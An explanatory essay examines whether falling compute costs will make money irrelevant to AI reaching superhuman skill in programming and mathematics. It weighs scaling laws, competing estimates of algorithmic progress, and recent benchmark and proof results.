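# Will the cost of training and development stop mattering for AI progress in programming and mathematics?

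## What would it mean for cost to stop mattering?

Developers build modern AI models by adjusting the parameters of a very large network until its outputs improve, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Researchers call this arithmetic compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers have to buy or rent compute, so AI progress and spending have risen together. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023, according to the research institute Epoch AI's trend-tracking page, *AI scaling*. Yet the compute needed to reach any given level of skill keeps falling, and some forecasters infer that money will soon make little difference to when AI surpasses the best human programmers and mathematicians. Critics reply that these savings depend on ever larger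 budgets, and that each new generation of models costs more than the last.

Training compute produces a model, inference compute runs the finished model on each task, and experiment compute covers the trial runs and research around the final training run. A developer can spread the cost of training over every later use but has to pay for inference again with each new task. A commenter in *o3* (2024), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, gave this as a reason why inference budgets would probably not grow as far as training budgets had. Another objected that the two costs are not fully separate, because a developer can pay once for an expensive model's answers and then train a cheaper model on them, a technique called distillation.

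### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case that cost will stop mattering goes like this:

1. The training compute needed for a fixed capability falls several-fold each year.
2. That fall does not depend on larger compute budgets. It would continue if budgets stood still.
3. Machines can check answers in programming and mathematics, by running the code or verifying the proof, so training in these fields is cheap.
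4. Running a finished model on a task costs less than paying a person to do it.
5. The money available to developers grows faster than whatever cost remains.

Therefore cost no longer governs when superhuman performance in programming and mathematics arrives.

Premise 5 differs somewhat from the rest. Premises 1 to 4 describe a cost that shrinks until it no longer matters, whereas under premise 5 a large bill may remain but investors will cover it. That is a claim about capital markets, and it could fail if funding became scarce, even if every technical premise held. The argument depends most on premise 2, though. If smaller budgets would slow the discovery of savings, then the yearly fall in cost in premise 1 depends on how much developers spend.

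### Who has held it

No single author appears to have defended all five premises together. The argument combines claims from several authors, some of whom would reject its conclusion.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through long chains of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported its results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Paying a person to solve a puzzle would cost about $5, while o3 cost about $27 per puzzle with 6 attempts and thousands of dollars with 1,024. ARC Prize still expected the gap in cost to close soon, and advised readers to "plan for these capabilities to become competitive with human work". It also argued something close to premise 2, that no amount of extra compute would have got these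 scores out of GPT-4 and that further progress would come from new ideas.

In the LessWrong thread, one participant applied o3's price on the puzzles to FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard, unpublished mathematics problems. o3 had solved about 25% of them, and the estimate came to roughly $14,500 per correct answer, probably more than a specialist mathematician would charge. Another participant replied that it was a mistake to anchor on that figure, because once a system can solve such problems at all, developers should find shortcuts that make the same ability "orders of magnitude cheaper" within months. Someone objected that this had been false for nearly every AI milestone of the previous decade. Five months after GPT-4's release, for example, nobody had a version that was a thousand times cheaper. The participant who had predicted the savings said they would change their mind if o3's method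 proved hard to make that much cheaper.

Elsewhere in *o3*, a commenter offered a version of premise 3. OpenAI seemed to have a training method that rewards a model for answers a program can verify, and the commenter saw no clear reason why it should stop short of "very superhuman performance" in checkable fields. But the method called for checkable tasks, better algorithms and more compute, so the argument supports the claim that superhuman skill is reachable without showing that it will be cheap to reach.

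When Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, drew attention to o3's costs, many people gave him the same reassurance that the price would quickly come down. He wrote in April 2025 that when he checked, ARC Prize had instead raised its estimate tenfold (Ord, 2025). It has since cut the estimate to $26 and $4,560 per puzzle. These revisions are weak evidence for either side, because each replaced one stand-in price with another, borrowed from a different OpenAI product, and the o3 that OpenAI eventually released was not the version ARC Prize had tested.

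Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the most prominent person to argue that costs are falling. In *Three Observations* (2025), he wrote that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that July Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that the industry was about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter". But he also wrote in the essay that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on training and running it, that spending more brings predictable gains, and that he saw no reason for exponentially rising investment to stop soon. So he accepts something like premises 1 and 5 of the five-premise argument, but he does not draw its conclusion and still thinks that spending more money leads to progress.

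### Falling costs and diminishing returns

Over time, better algorithms or data reduce the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. This is software progress, which many authors call algorithmic progress. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Researchers combine software and hardware in a single quantity called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date. A developer who uses the same number of chips as last year, with software ten times as efficient, has ten times the effective compute.

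The other fact is the scaling law, a regularity that researchers found by training models of many sizes and recording their errors. In its common form it reads

L(C) = E + kC^(-a)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, and C is training compute. E is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute a developer used, because text is partly unpredictable. k and a are positive constants fitted to the experiments, and a is well below 1.

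More compute can reduce only the error above the floor, L - E = kC^(-a). Halving this error takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute. If a were 0.1, that would be 2^10, or 1,024 times as much. Halving it again would take another factor of 1,024, or about a million times the original compute, and would remove only half as much error as the first halving.

Inference follows a similar pattern. Ord pointed out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that OpenAI's charts of accuracy against thinking time look like steady upward lines only because the horizontal axis is logarithmic. Each further gain of the same size costs several times as much as the previous one.

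Diminishing returns in loss need not mean diminishing returns in usefulness. A slightly lower loss might let a model finish a proof that it would otherwise nearly finish. Altman claims that the economic value of each equal step in intelligence rises faster than exponentially. The formula describes what it takes to lower prediction error, so it does not by itself give the cost of proving a theorem.

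Software progress enters the formula as a multiplier on compute. If A is the efficiency gained since the reference date, effective compute is AC, and the law becomes L = E + k(AC)^(-a). When A grows tenfold, a developer can reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute. That lowers the catch-up cost, which is the cost of reproducing a capability that some model already has. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how fast this happens by tracking the least training compute that any model has used to reach a given score. The frontier cost is the cost of reaching a capability that no model yet has. Software progress helps there too, but a new capability requires more effective compute, so a developer may well spend the whole saving, and more, to reach it.

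### Affordability, pace and returns

"Cost stops mattering" can mean at least three things, and people switch between them. It can mean that many actors can afford a given capability, that a shortage of money does not delay the leading developers' next advance, or that extra money no longer buys better results.

The scaling law shows how affordability can hold without the other two. Suppose that a is 0.1, that software improves tenfold a year for everyone, and that a leading developer has just finished a training run costing $1 billion. Three years later, anyone can match that model's quality for about $1 million, which many firms and universities can afford. The leader wants to halve the remaining gap, which takes 1,024 times the effective compute. With a fixed budget, software progress alone achieves this in about three years. If the leader also raises its compute fourfold a year (roughly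 the growth rate Epoch AI finds for Anthropic's compute spending), effective compute grows fortyfold a year and the wait drops to a little under two years. The extra spending saves the leader more than a year, and on any given date a bigger budget would still have produced a better model.

The $1 billion and the value of a are invented for illustration, but the pattern holds for other values. Even when copies of the last model get cheaper, the leader can still spend more to get the next one sooner. The example also favors the five-premise argument by assuming that software improves at the same speed regardless of spending. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. If that still holds, a frozen budget would slow software progress too, and the wait would be longer than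 three years.

The claim about pace would be true if something other than money were holding the leaders back, such as a missing idea or a shortage of chips that no bid could relieve. It would also be true if, as in Premise 5, funding were so plentiful that developers never had to wait for it. Cost would then remain enormous but stop causing delay, and a fall in investment would bring the delay back. The claim about returns is stronger still. Under the scaling law, it holds only close to the floor E, where hardly any removable error is left.

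Epoch AI cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell by a factor of more than one trillion between 1945 and 2006. Yet spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1% of GDP by 2000. Old workloads became almost free, but buyers kept finding larger ones. AI may not follow the same pattern, but this history shows that a falling unit price doesn't necessarily mean the leading developers will spend less.

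### What counts as superhuman, and where systems stand

The conclusion also depends on what "superhuman" means. A system could count as superhuman because it outscores experts on a fixed benchmark, solves open problems that experts have failed to solve, or does the same work as experts at least as well and for less money. A system can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. In 2024, ARC Prize judged that o3 was arguably approaching human-level performance on the puzzles, but it still cost at least five times as much as a person.

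In mathematics, the benchmark standard can measure little further improvement. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of the benchmark, and declares that tier saturated. More spending can add at most two percentage points on that test, so the claim about returns is trivially true there, but this doesn't show that more spending has stopped producing better mathematics.

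Results on open problems in the last few months have been extraordinary and hard to assess. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, with a formal version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Five physicists convened by the company accepted the proof on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They checked that the Lean code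 corresponded to the problem, but they do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The other half of the Yang–Mills prize problem, the mass gap, remains open.

The largest claim came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He supplied 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* described the proof before his peers had checked it, and on 28 November Brumfiel (2026), in *Did AI just solve a century-old math problem?*, reported that mathematicians were still trying to find out whether AI had solved the problem. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician quoted in Axios' *AI is changing math*, expects his field to move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". The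 abundance is uneven. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reported that a race to find high-ranking curves had exposed AI's current limits.

If at least the Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills results stand, AI has already passed the open-problem standard in parts of mathematics. That would not show that cost had stopped mattering in reaching it, because the results came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose spending on compute is growing threefold and fourfold a year respectively, according to Epoch AI.

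Programming looks less finished than mathematics. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Its *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra set the record on the mathematics version in September 2026 with 170, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering with 167 to Astra's 164. OpenAI nonetheless calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date. Both models scored 62 on the coding agent index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models. Astra scored 56% on one component of that index, Terminal-Bench v4.0, and 68% on another, DeepSWE, so a better model could still score higher, and more money might help produce one.

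Rankings of this kind are little help in comparing models with experts on cost and quality. Artificial Analysis puts Astra's cost at $7.09 per task at its highest effort setting, but the comparison also requires knowing what a programmer would charge for the same tasks and judging whose code was better.

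## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

The yearly fall in premise 1 is hard to measure. Almost nobody can afford to train large models with old and new software and compare how much compute each needed, so researchers mostly estimate the fall from models that companies have already released. For each model they need a release date, an estimate of its training compute and a score on some measure of capability. Release dates are easy to find, but many companies keep their training compute secret, and most benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare old and new models. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks this shortage of good data is the main reason the estimates are so uncertain.

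### Two ways to measure the fall

The simpler method is to pick a score and find the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line is fitted to these models' compute, on a logarithmic scale, against their release dates, and its slope gives the yearly reduction. If the first model used 10^25 FLOP and the record had fallen to 10^24 after 18 months, the compute needed fell about 4.6-fold a year.

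This method needs no theory of how compute produces skill, but each line rests on very few models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that a line through those two models implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, each year. The estimated rate also depends on which score is chosen as the threshold. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, found that in computer vision it could vary about tenfold between easy and hard thresholds.

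The other method is to fit a formula to every model in the dataset, including those that never held a record. One such formula is the scaling law with software included, L = E + k(AC)^(-a). If the efficiency gain A grows at a constant rate g, so that A = e^(gt) after t years, then

ln(L - E) = ln k - a ln C - agt

The fit gives one number for how quickly error falls as compute grows (a) and another for how quickly it falls over time when compute stays the same (ag). Dividing the second by the first gives g, and the compute needed to reach a given error falls by a factor of e^g each year.

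This makes better use of scarce data, but the estimate depends on the formula being accurate. The fit also has to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more compute, and developers adopted better algorithms and bought more compute over the same years. If both had risen exactly in step, no amount of this kind of data could show which had lowered the error.

### From threefold to sixtyfold

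The best-known estimate comes from the formula method. In 2024, a team at Epoch AI compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. The team found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a nearly threefold reduction each year. When Ho later reported the result with updated data, the interval had widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. The study covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It also ends before models that reason at length before they answer. The estimate is still a common reference point, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a figure of twofold to sixfold a year based on a 2024 study.

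Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced prediction error with a broader measure of capability. They worked out how hard different benchmarks were relative to each other, which let them put models on a single scale even if the models had not taken the same tests. They then assumed that

score = m log10(C) + b

where m is the number of points that a model gains from ten times as much compute, and b is the quality of its software. To find m, they used 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama, because models within one generation share most of their software. With m in hand they could calculate b for every other model and see how fast it rose.

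Their main estimate was sixfold a year, but the interval ran from twofold to fiftyfold, largely because 12 models are too few to estimate m precisely. Suppose b rises by 10 points a year. If ten times the compute is worth 10 points, software improves tenfold a year. If it is worth 20 points, the improvement is only about threefold, and if it is worth 5 points, a hundredfold. Two other analyses of the data gave central estimates of twentyfold and tenfold. The tenfold figure came from fitting lines, and the estimates from individual lines ranged from twofold to 400-fold.

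Aaron Scher, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the highest estimates in December 2025. Using models released between March 2023 and September 2025, he fitted lines to the compute needed to reach each of 12 scores on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, which averages 10 benchmarks. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores where he trusted the data more was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. Individual lines ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, and each was based on at most eight models. For the following year, Scher expected a twentyfold fall, below his weighted average, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

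He checked the result against two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about an eleventh of the training compute, which works out to a fall of about 46-fold a year. But the newer model also wrote about seven times as much text on the same benchmarks, which offsets some of the saving in training compute each time someone runs the model.

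After reviewing these estimates in February 2026, Ho guessed that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, give or take a factor of five. He meant this to cover all training compute, including post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. He based the figure on judgment rather than calculation, and admitted that it might change from one day to the next.

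The threefold and sixtyfold estimates measure different things. Epoch AI's 2024 study tracked how well models predicted text over a decade of pretraining. Scher tracked benchmark scores over two and a half recent years, when developers were adding reasoning and training small models on the outputs of larger ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to leave such distilled models out of their main analysis, whereas Scher kept them in, reasoning that a developer trying to catch up can and will use stronger models for help. Scher's choice seems right for estimating the cost of catching up. But his figure doesn't show how much more a leading developer gets out of its own compute each year, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

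### Later estimates, and estimates for mathematics and code

Estimates of the overall rate have changed little since February. Epoch AI lists no newer one among its publications on software progress, and *The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, still gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold.

The most recent figure is lower. In October, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, averaged four published estimates and got about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. He gave half the weight to the falling price of running finished models, because he wanted to know how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. He split the other half among Epoch AI's 2024 result, an estimate for image recognition, and an experimental estimate of 1.1-fold that counts only gains that do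 not depend on the size of the training run. These three average about twofold a year, but they cover roughly the decade from 2012 and so miss most of the period that Scher studied. Tadepalli thinks that the sources disagree by an order of magnitude and that better measurement of this rate should be a priority.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) comes closest to measuring a rate for mathematics. It fits a formula to 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, with separate terms for compute, release period and developer. Between the first period and the last, progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and by a factor of 11 on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. The midpoints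 of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the yearly factors are roughly 3.5 and 4.4.

The fall was less smooth than those yearly figures suggest. On MMLU-Pro, the fit shows a gain between the first and second periods but none between the second and third. The estimate also depends heavily on which models are included. The same formula implies a gain of about fiftyfold over the 20 months for the larger models from ten major developers, but only 1.7-fold for those developers' smaller models, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain.

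Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which have probably helped more in mathematics than in most subjects. Ho and Arden Berg estimated for Epoch AI that the first reasoning models raised efficiency roughly tenfold on benchmarks such as MATH. That was a single jump, so it can't be turned into a yearly rate, but it suggests that the 4.4-fold figure is too low for the period since.

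For programming, the nearest equivalent uses a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. Most of the tasks involve software or research. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker used this measure instead of benchmark scores and estimated software progress at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold, according to figures Tadepalli gives. On this evidence, compute needs may fall somewhat faster in mathematics than elsewhere, while the rate for programming seems close to that for AI in general.

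### Do laboratories with better software distort the result?

In Epoch AI's 2024 formula, every laboratory has equally good software at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that this assumption is plainly false and can bias the estimate in either direction.

If the laboratories with the best software also train on the most data, the fit attributes some of the gains from software to the extra data and understates software progress. But a laboratory with better software might decide not to pay for a larger training run because a modest one is enough to beat its rivals. Larger runs then look less useful than they are, which makes the estimate of a too small. Because g is calculated by dividing by a, this makes progress look faster than it was.

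Whitfill had some reason to suspect the second kind of bias. Controlled experiments, which keep the software the same, give an exponent of around 0.37 for training data, whereas Epoch AI's fit gave around 0.04. Correcting this number alone would divide g by about nine. Because g is in an exponent, a threefold yearly saving would shrink to about 1.13-fold. A capability that costs $1 billion to train today would still cost about $780 million in two years, which would make Premise 1 false.

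Whitfill stresses that the ninefold figure is only a first pass, and the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The Epoch AI team attributed the difference to the scale of the models in its dataset. Whitfill also ran simulations using the original study's dataset sizes and dates and a true growth rate of 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% when software quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was -0.5. So a fairly strong bias in the direction he suspected roughly doubled the estimated rate. He warns against taking the exact figures seriously, since they depend on how much software quality varies between laboratories, which nobody knows.

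Ho, who led the 2024 study, accepted that the objection was potentially devastating. He still thinks the compute needed for a given capability probably falls several-fold a year, because quite different approaches all allow for that rate and he doubts that this is a coincidence. But Whitfill's argument applies to almost any estimate that relies on existing models, so several approaches could share the same bias.

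Mertens and colleagues are more helpful here, because their formula lets efficiency differ between developers. They found that some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same result, so Whitfill was right to reject the assumption that all laboratories are alike. After allowing for these differences, they still found that shared progress reduced the compute needed several-fold a year. Some bias could easily remain, because their formula treats a developer's advantage as constant over time, and models from the same developer still differed 41-fold in efficiency between the 10th and 90th percentiles. But the full ninefold correction is unlikely to be needed.

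### Do a few wasteful models drive MIRI's estimate?

A critic of Scher's figures argued that they came mostly from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. It was widely believed that Meta and xAI had trained these models with enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient software. If the developer of the first model to reach a score wasted most of the compute, the next model to reach it will look like a breakthrough in efficiency even if its developer did nothing new.

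Scher replied that the Llama model was on the trend and that steep lines also appeared at scores where neither model was involved. When he reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew the claim, but noted that removing two models had still changed the average a lot, and preferred the median.

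The critic had a point that Scher's estimate is fragile. The steepest of his lines, at a score of 45, fell 30,000-fold a year, and without it his weighted average would be about 25-fold. Because the method uses the model with the least training compute at each score, it is also very sensitive to errors that understate a model's compute. An early version of the analysis gave around 200-fold a year, until Scher found that the database had the wrong training compute for a couple of models. Roughly 16-fold to 25-fold a year seems a fairer summary of his data than 60-fold.

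Scher and the critic also made similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025, after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher expected that a year later a model could score 65 with as little as about a twentieth of that compute, and the critic expected about a thirteenth. Nobody appears to have published a check of the forecasts since they came due.

### What the data leave out

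Few companies publish how much compute they use for post-training, so most datasets count only pretraining. This can exaggerate progress, because a recent model that went through heavy post-training appears to have needed less compute than it did. Scher thinks the effect is small in his data, because he believes that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of his models, though not for Grok 4. Studies that look only at pretraining can also understate progress, because they miss any improvement in post-training. Anthropic once estimated that improvement at threefold a year, but called the estimate informal and gave no reasoning for it.

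Tuning models to benchmarks can exaggerate progress but not understate it. A small new model may match a large old one on the test and still be worse at everything else. Ho would lower the estimates only slightly for this, since models do carry over some of what they learn to other tasks. The problem may be worse in mathematics. When Mertens and colleagues compared models from the same developer, the gap in efficiency between the 10th and 90th percentiles was 186-fold on the hard MATH problems and 41-fold on the broad test. They suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics. The scores alone don't show whether such targeting improves mathematical ability or only test results.

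Comparing what an old model cost to train with what it costs to match it now avoids some of these problems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, does this for GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, roughly 600 times less. Cheaper hardware accounts for perhaps a factor of six, which leaves a factor of about 100 for software, or a little under two per year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so larger models may well have seen faster gains, but a high rate measured over two years need not hold for seven.

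The essay also questions a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the rate was about fourfold a year in 2025, on the grounds that this would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which is not credible. Double counting may partly explain the high figure. Suppose a company buys more chips, finds that they now spend more time waiting for each other, and rewrites its code to get them working at full speed again. Its engineers might reasonably call that a software gain, but anyone who has already counted the new chips as extra compute would be counting the same improvement twice. The compounding argument is a little unfair to Amodei, though, because he cited an estimate of about 1.7-fold a year from 2020 and thought the pace had probably picked up a lot since then.

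Premise 1 holds up reasonably well if "several-fold" is read literally. A twofold to fourfold fall in compute each year fits the long record of pretraining. For matching recent models on benchmarks, a yearly fall of tenfold or somewhat more is plausible, but sixtyfold looks too high.

### What these rates would do to a $1 billion training run

The uncertainty has large practical consequences. Here is how the cost of reproducing a capability would fall if it took a $1 billion training run today and the price of compute did not change:

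| Fall in compute needed per year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $500 million | $250 million | 10 years |
| Threefold | $333 million | $111 million | 6.3 years |
| Tenfold | $100 million | $10 million | 3 years |
| Fiftyfold | $20 million | $0.4 million | 1.8 years |

Ho's 80% interval runs from the table's top row to its bottom row. If the compute needed falls twofold a year, only a large company could afford to copy the model in two years, whereas a university department could if it falls fiftyfold a year. The table covers only the final training run, not the staff, data or trial runs a developer would also need.

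Even the bottom row describes catch-up cost. A line through the cheapest models at some score begins with the first model to reach it, whose developer had to pay the frontier cost. The slope shows how much less the followers paid. It can't be used to predict the cost of the next capability up, which might be $3 billion or $30 billion in two years' time.

Followers also have advantages the leader lacked. They know the capability is achievable, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can often train on the leader's outputs. But as Ho notes, training on those outputs (distillation) can't take a developer beyond the leader's level with the same compute.

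To measure how fast the compute requirement falls at the frontier, a researcher would have to know how well old methods would have performed with today's compute. No one in 2012 trained a model with the compute available in 2025, so researchers usually train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

In the data that Mertens and colleagues collected, the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell while the compute used to set new records rose. Among the major developers, the least compute that any model needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell about fiftyfold, and with small developers included it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Meanwhile, the best score rose from 30%, for Llama 2 70B, to 85%, for GPT-4.5, and the compute behind the best model rose almost 5,000-fold. They calculated that the extra compute was enough to explain the entire improvement in the best score. OpenAI has not disclosed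 the compute figure for GPT-4.5, so they used an outsider's estimate, but compute remained the main factor when they excluded all such estimates. It also remained the main factor, though by a smaller margin, when they added the few reasoning models they had.

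## Do efficiency gains depend on buying more compute?

According to premise 2, the compute needed for a fixed capability would keep falling even if developers' budgets stopped growing. Records of released models can't settle this, because budgets grew throughout the years they cover. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments instead, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to know which inventions had made software about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain implied by Epoch AI's 2024 study of language models. They trained small models with and without the best-known inventions and measured how much compute each one saved.

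### What the inventions save on a small model

The team started from a modern language model with only 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an older equivalent, retrained the model, and compared the compute the two versions needed to reach the same loss. In these tests, called ablations, most of the savings were small. A newer activation function, the formula each unit of the network applies to its input, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding each word's position in the text cut it by a factor of 1.44. Newer schedules for changing the learning rate during a run made less than 5% difference. One of the largest savings, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range.

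The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the saving from replacing the earlier type of network, suggests that the modern model should be 21.7 times as efficient as its predecessor, but the team measured 7.9 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the parts around it don't fit. Removing one part at a time therefore makes each part look more important than it was. Using other researchers' results, the team estimated that the inventions they had not tested reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold. That put the total below 100-fold and left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

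### Two changes that save more at larger scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that as models grow, two of the changes are scale-dependent improvements, meaning that the savings from them increase with the amount of compute.

The first is the switch to the Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Before its invention in 2017, the leading language models were mostly long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process text one word at a time and keep a compressed memory of the earlier words. A Transformer can use all the earlier words in its input directly. The team trained both kinds on the same web text at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers, and fitted the scaling law L = E + kC^(-a) to each. The exponent a was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers.

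Because of this seemingly small difference in exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM but about 1,700 times as much with a Transformer. A 2017-style Transformer, without four later improvements, had an exponent of 0.089, so almost all of the change in exponent came from the Transformer itself.

The second change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind, which trained a model named Chinchilla to test the idea, found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2-fold each. The older advice did little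 harm at the sizes Kaplan's team had studied, but the larger the model, the further its training text fell below the best amount. According to Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting the division barely reduces the compute needed at 10^19 FLOP but cuts it about sevenfold at 10^23.

The team then extrapolated to roughly 10^22 FLOP, the trend level for notable models in 2023. Their reconstruction gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the team compares their logarithms, and by that measure the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the two scale-dependent changes, supply 88% of the gain. The total is still between six and seven times smaller than Epoch AI's figure of 22,000. Better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, or many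 small inventions might explain the difference.

### Why the gain grows

The growth follows from the two exponents. Suppose the old method's reducible loss is kC^(-a) and the new method's is hD^(-b), where C and D are the compute that each uses and b is larger than a. They reach the same loss when

kC^(-a) = hD^(-b)

Solving for D gives

D = (h/k)^(1/b) × C^(a/b)

The compute-equivalent gain is C/D, the factor by which the old method needs more compute to match the new one:

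C/D = constant × C^(1 - a/b)

If a and b were equal, the exponent would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale, which is the assumption in Epoch AI's 2024 formula. When b is larger, the gain grows without limit as compute increases. In terms of the new method's compute, D, the gain grows as D^(b/a - 1). With the exponents for LSTMs and Transformers, the gain grows as C^0.28 in the old method's compute, or as D^0.39 in the new method's. Both describe the same curve, so it matters which method's compute a figure refers to.

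Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, gives two gains from the paper, both at the Transformer's compute: 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. The gain rises 4.1-fold as compute rises 30-fold, so it scales with compute to the power of ln 4.1 / ln 30, or about 0.42. Reaching 10^23 FLOP takes another 3.3 million times as much compute, which, with the same exponent, multiplies the gain by a little over 500, to roughly 14,000. Ho's figure for 10^23 is "over 20,000×".

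The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted give a third answer. Here they are next to the curve through Ho's two points:

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Gain from Ho's two points | Gain from the fitted curves |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 3 × 10^16 | 26 | 23 |
| 10^19 | 290 | 220 |
| 10^21 | 2,000 | 1,300 |
| 10^23 | 14,000 | 7,900 |

The columns nearly agree in the first two rows, where the team had measurements, and differ almost twofold in the last. An exponent of 0.44 instead of 0.42 would reach 20,000. Part of the remaining difference may come from definitions, since an earlier version of the paper gave 21,400-fold for 2 × 10^23 FLOP and included improvements made after the Transformer.

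### How much to trust the extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive their total was to the difference between the two exponents. When they changed this difference by 25% in either direction and held the loss at 10^16 FLOP to its measured value, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they also let the curves shift at that point, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. In the earlier version of the paper, the total was 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress in all of these cases, so that finding is much more robust than the total.

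Ho describes the method as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", from about 10^18 FLOP to 10^23. The extrapolation is even longer for LSTMs. The team's LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, but if an LSTM is 14,000 times less efficient than a Transformer trained with 10^23 FLOP, the LSTM would need about 10^27 to match it. Nobody has trained an LSTM at anything like that scale, and its loss might not follow the same curve that far.

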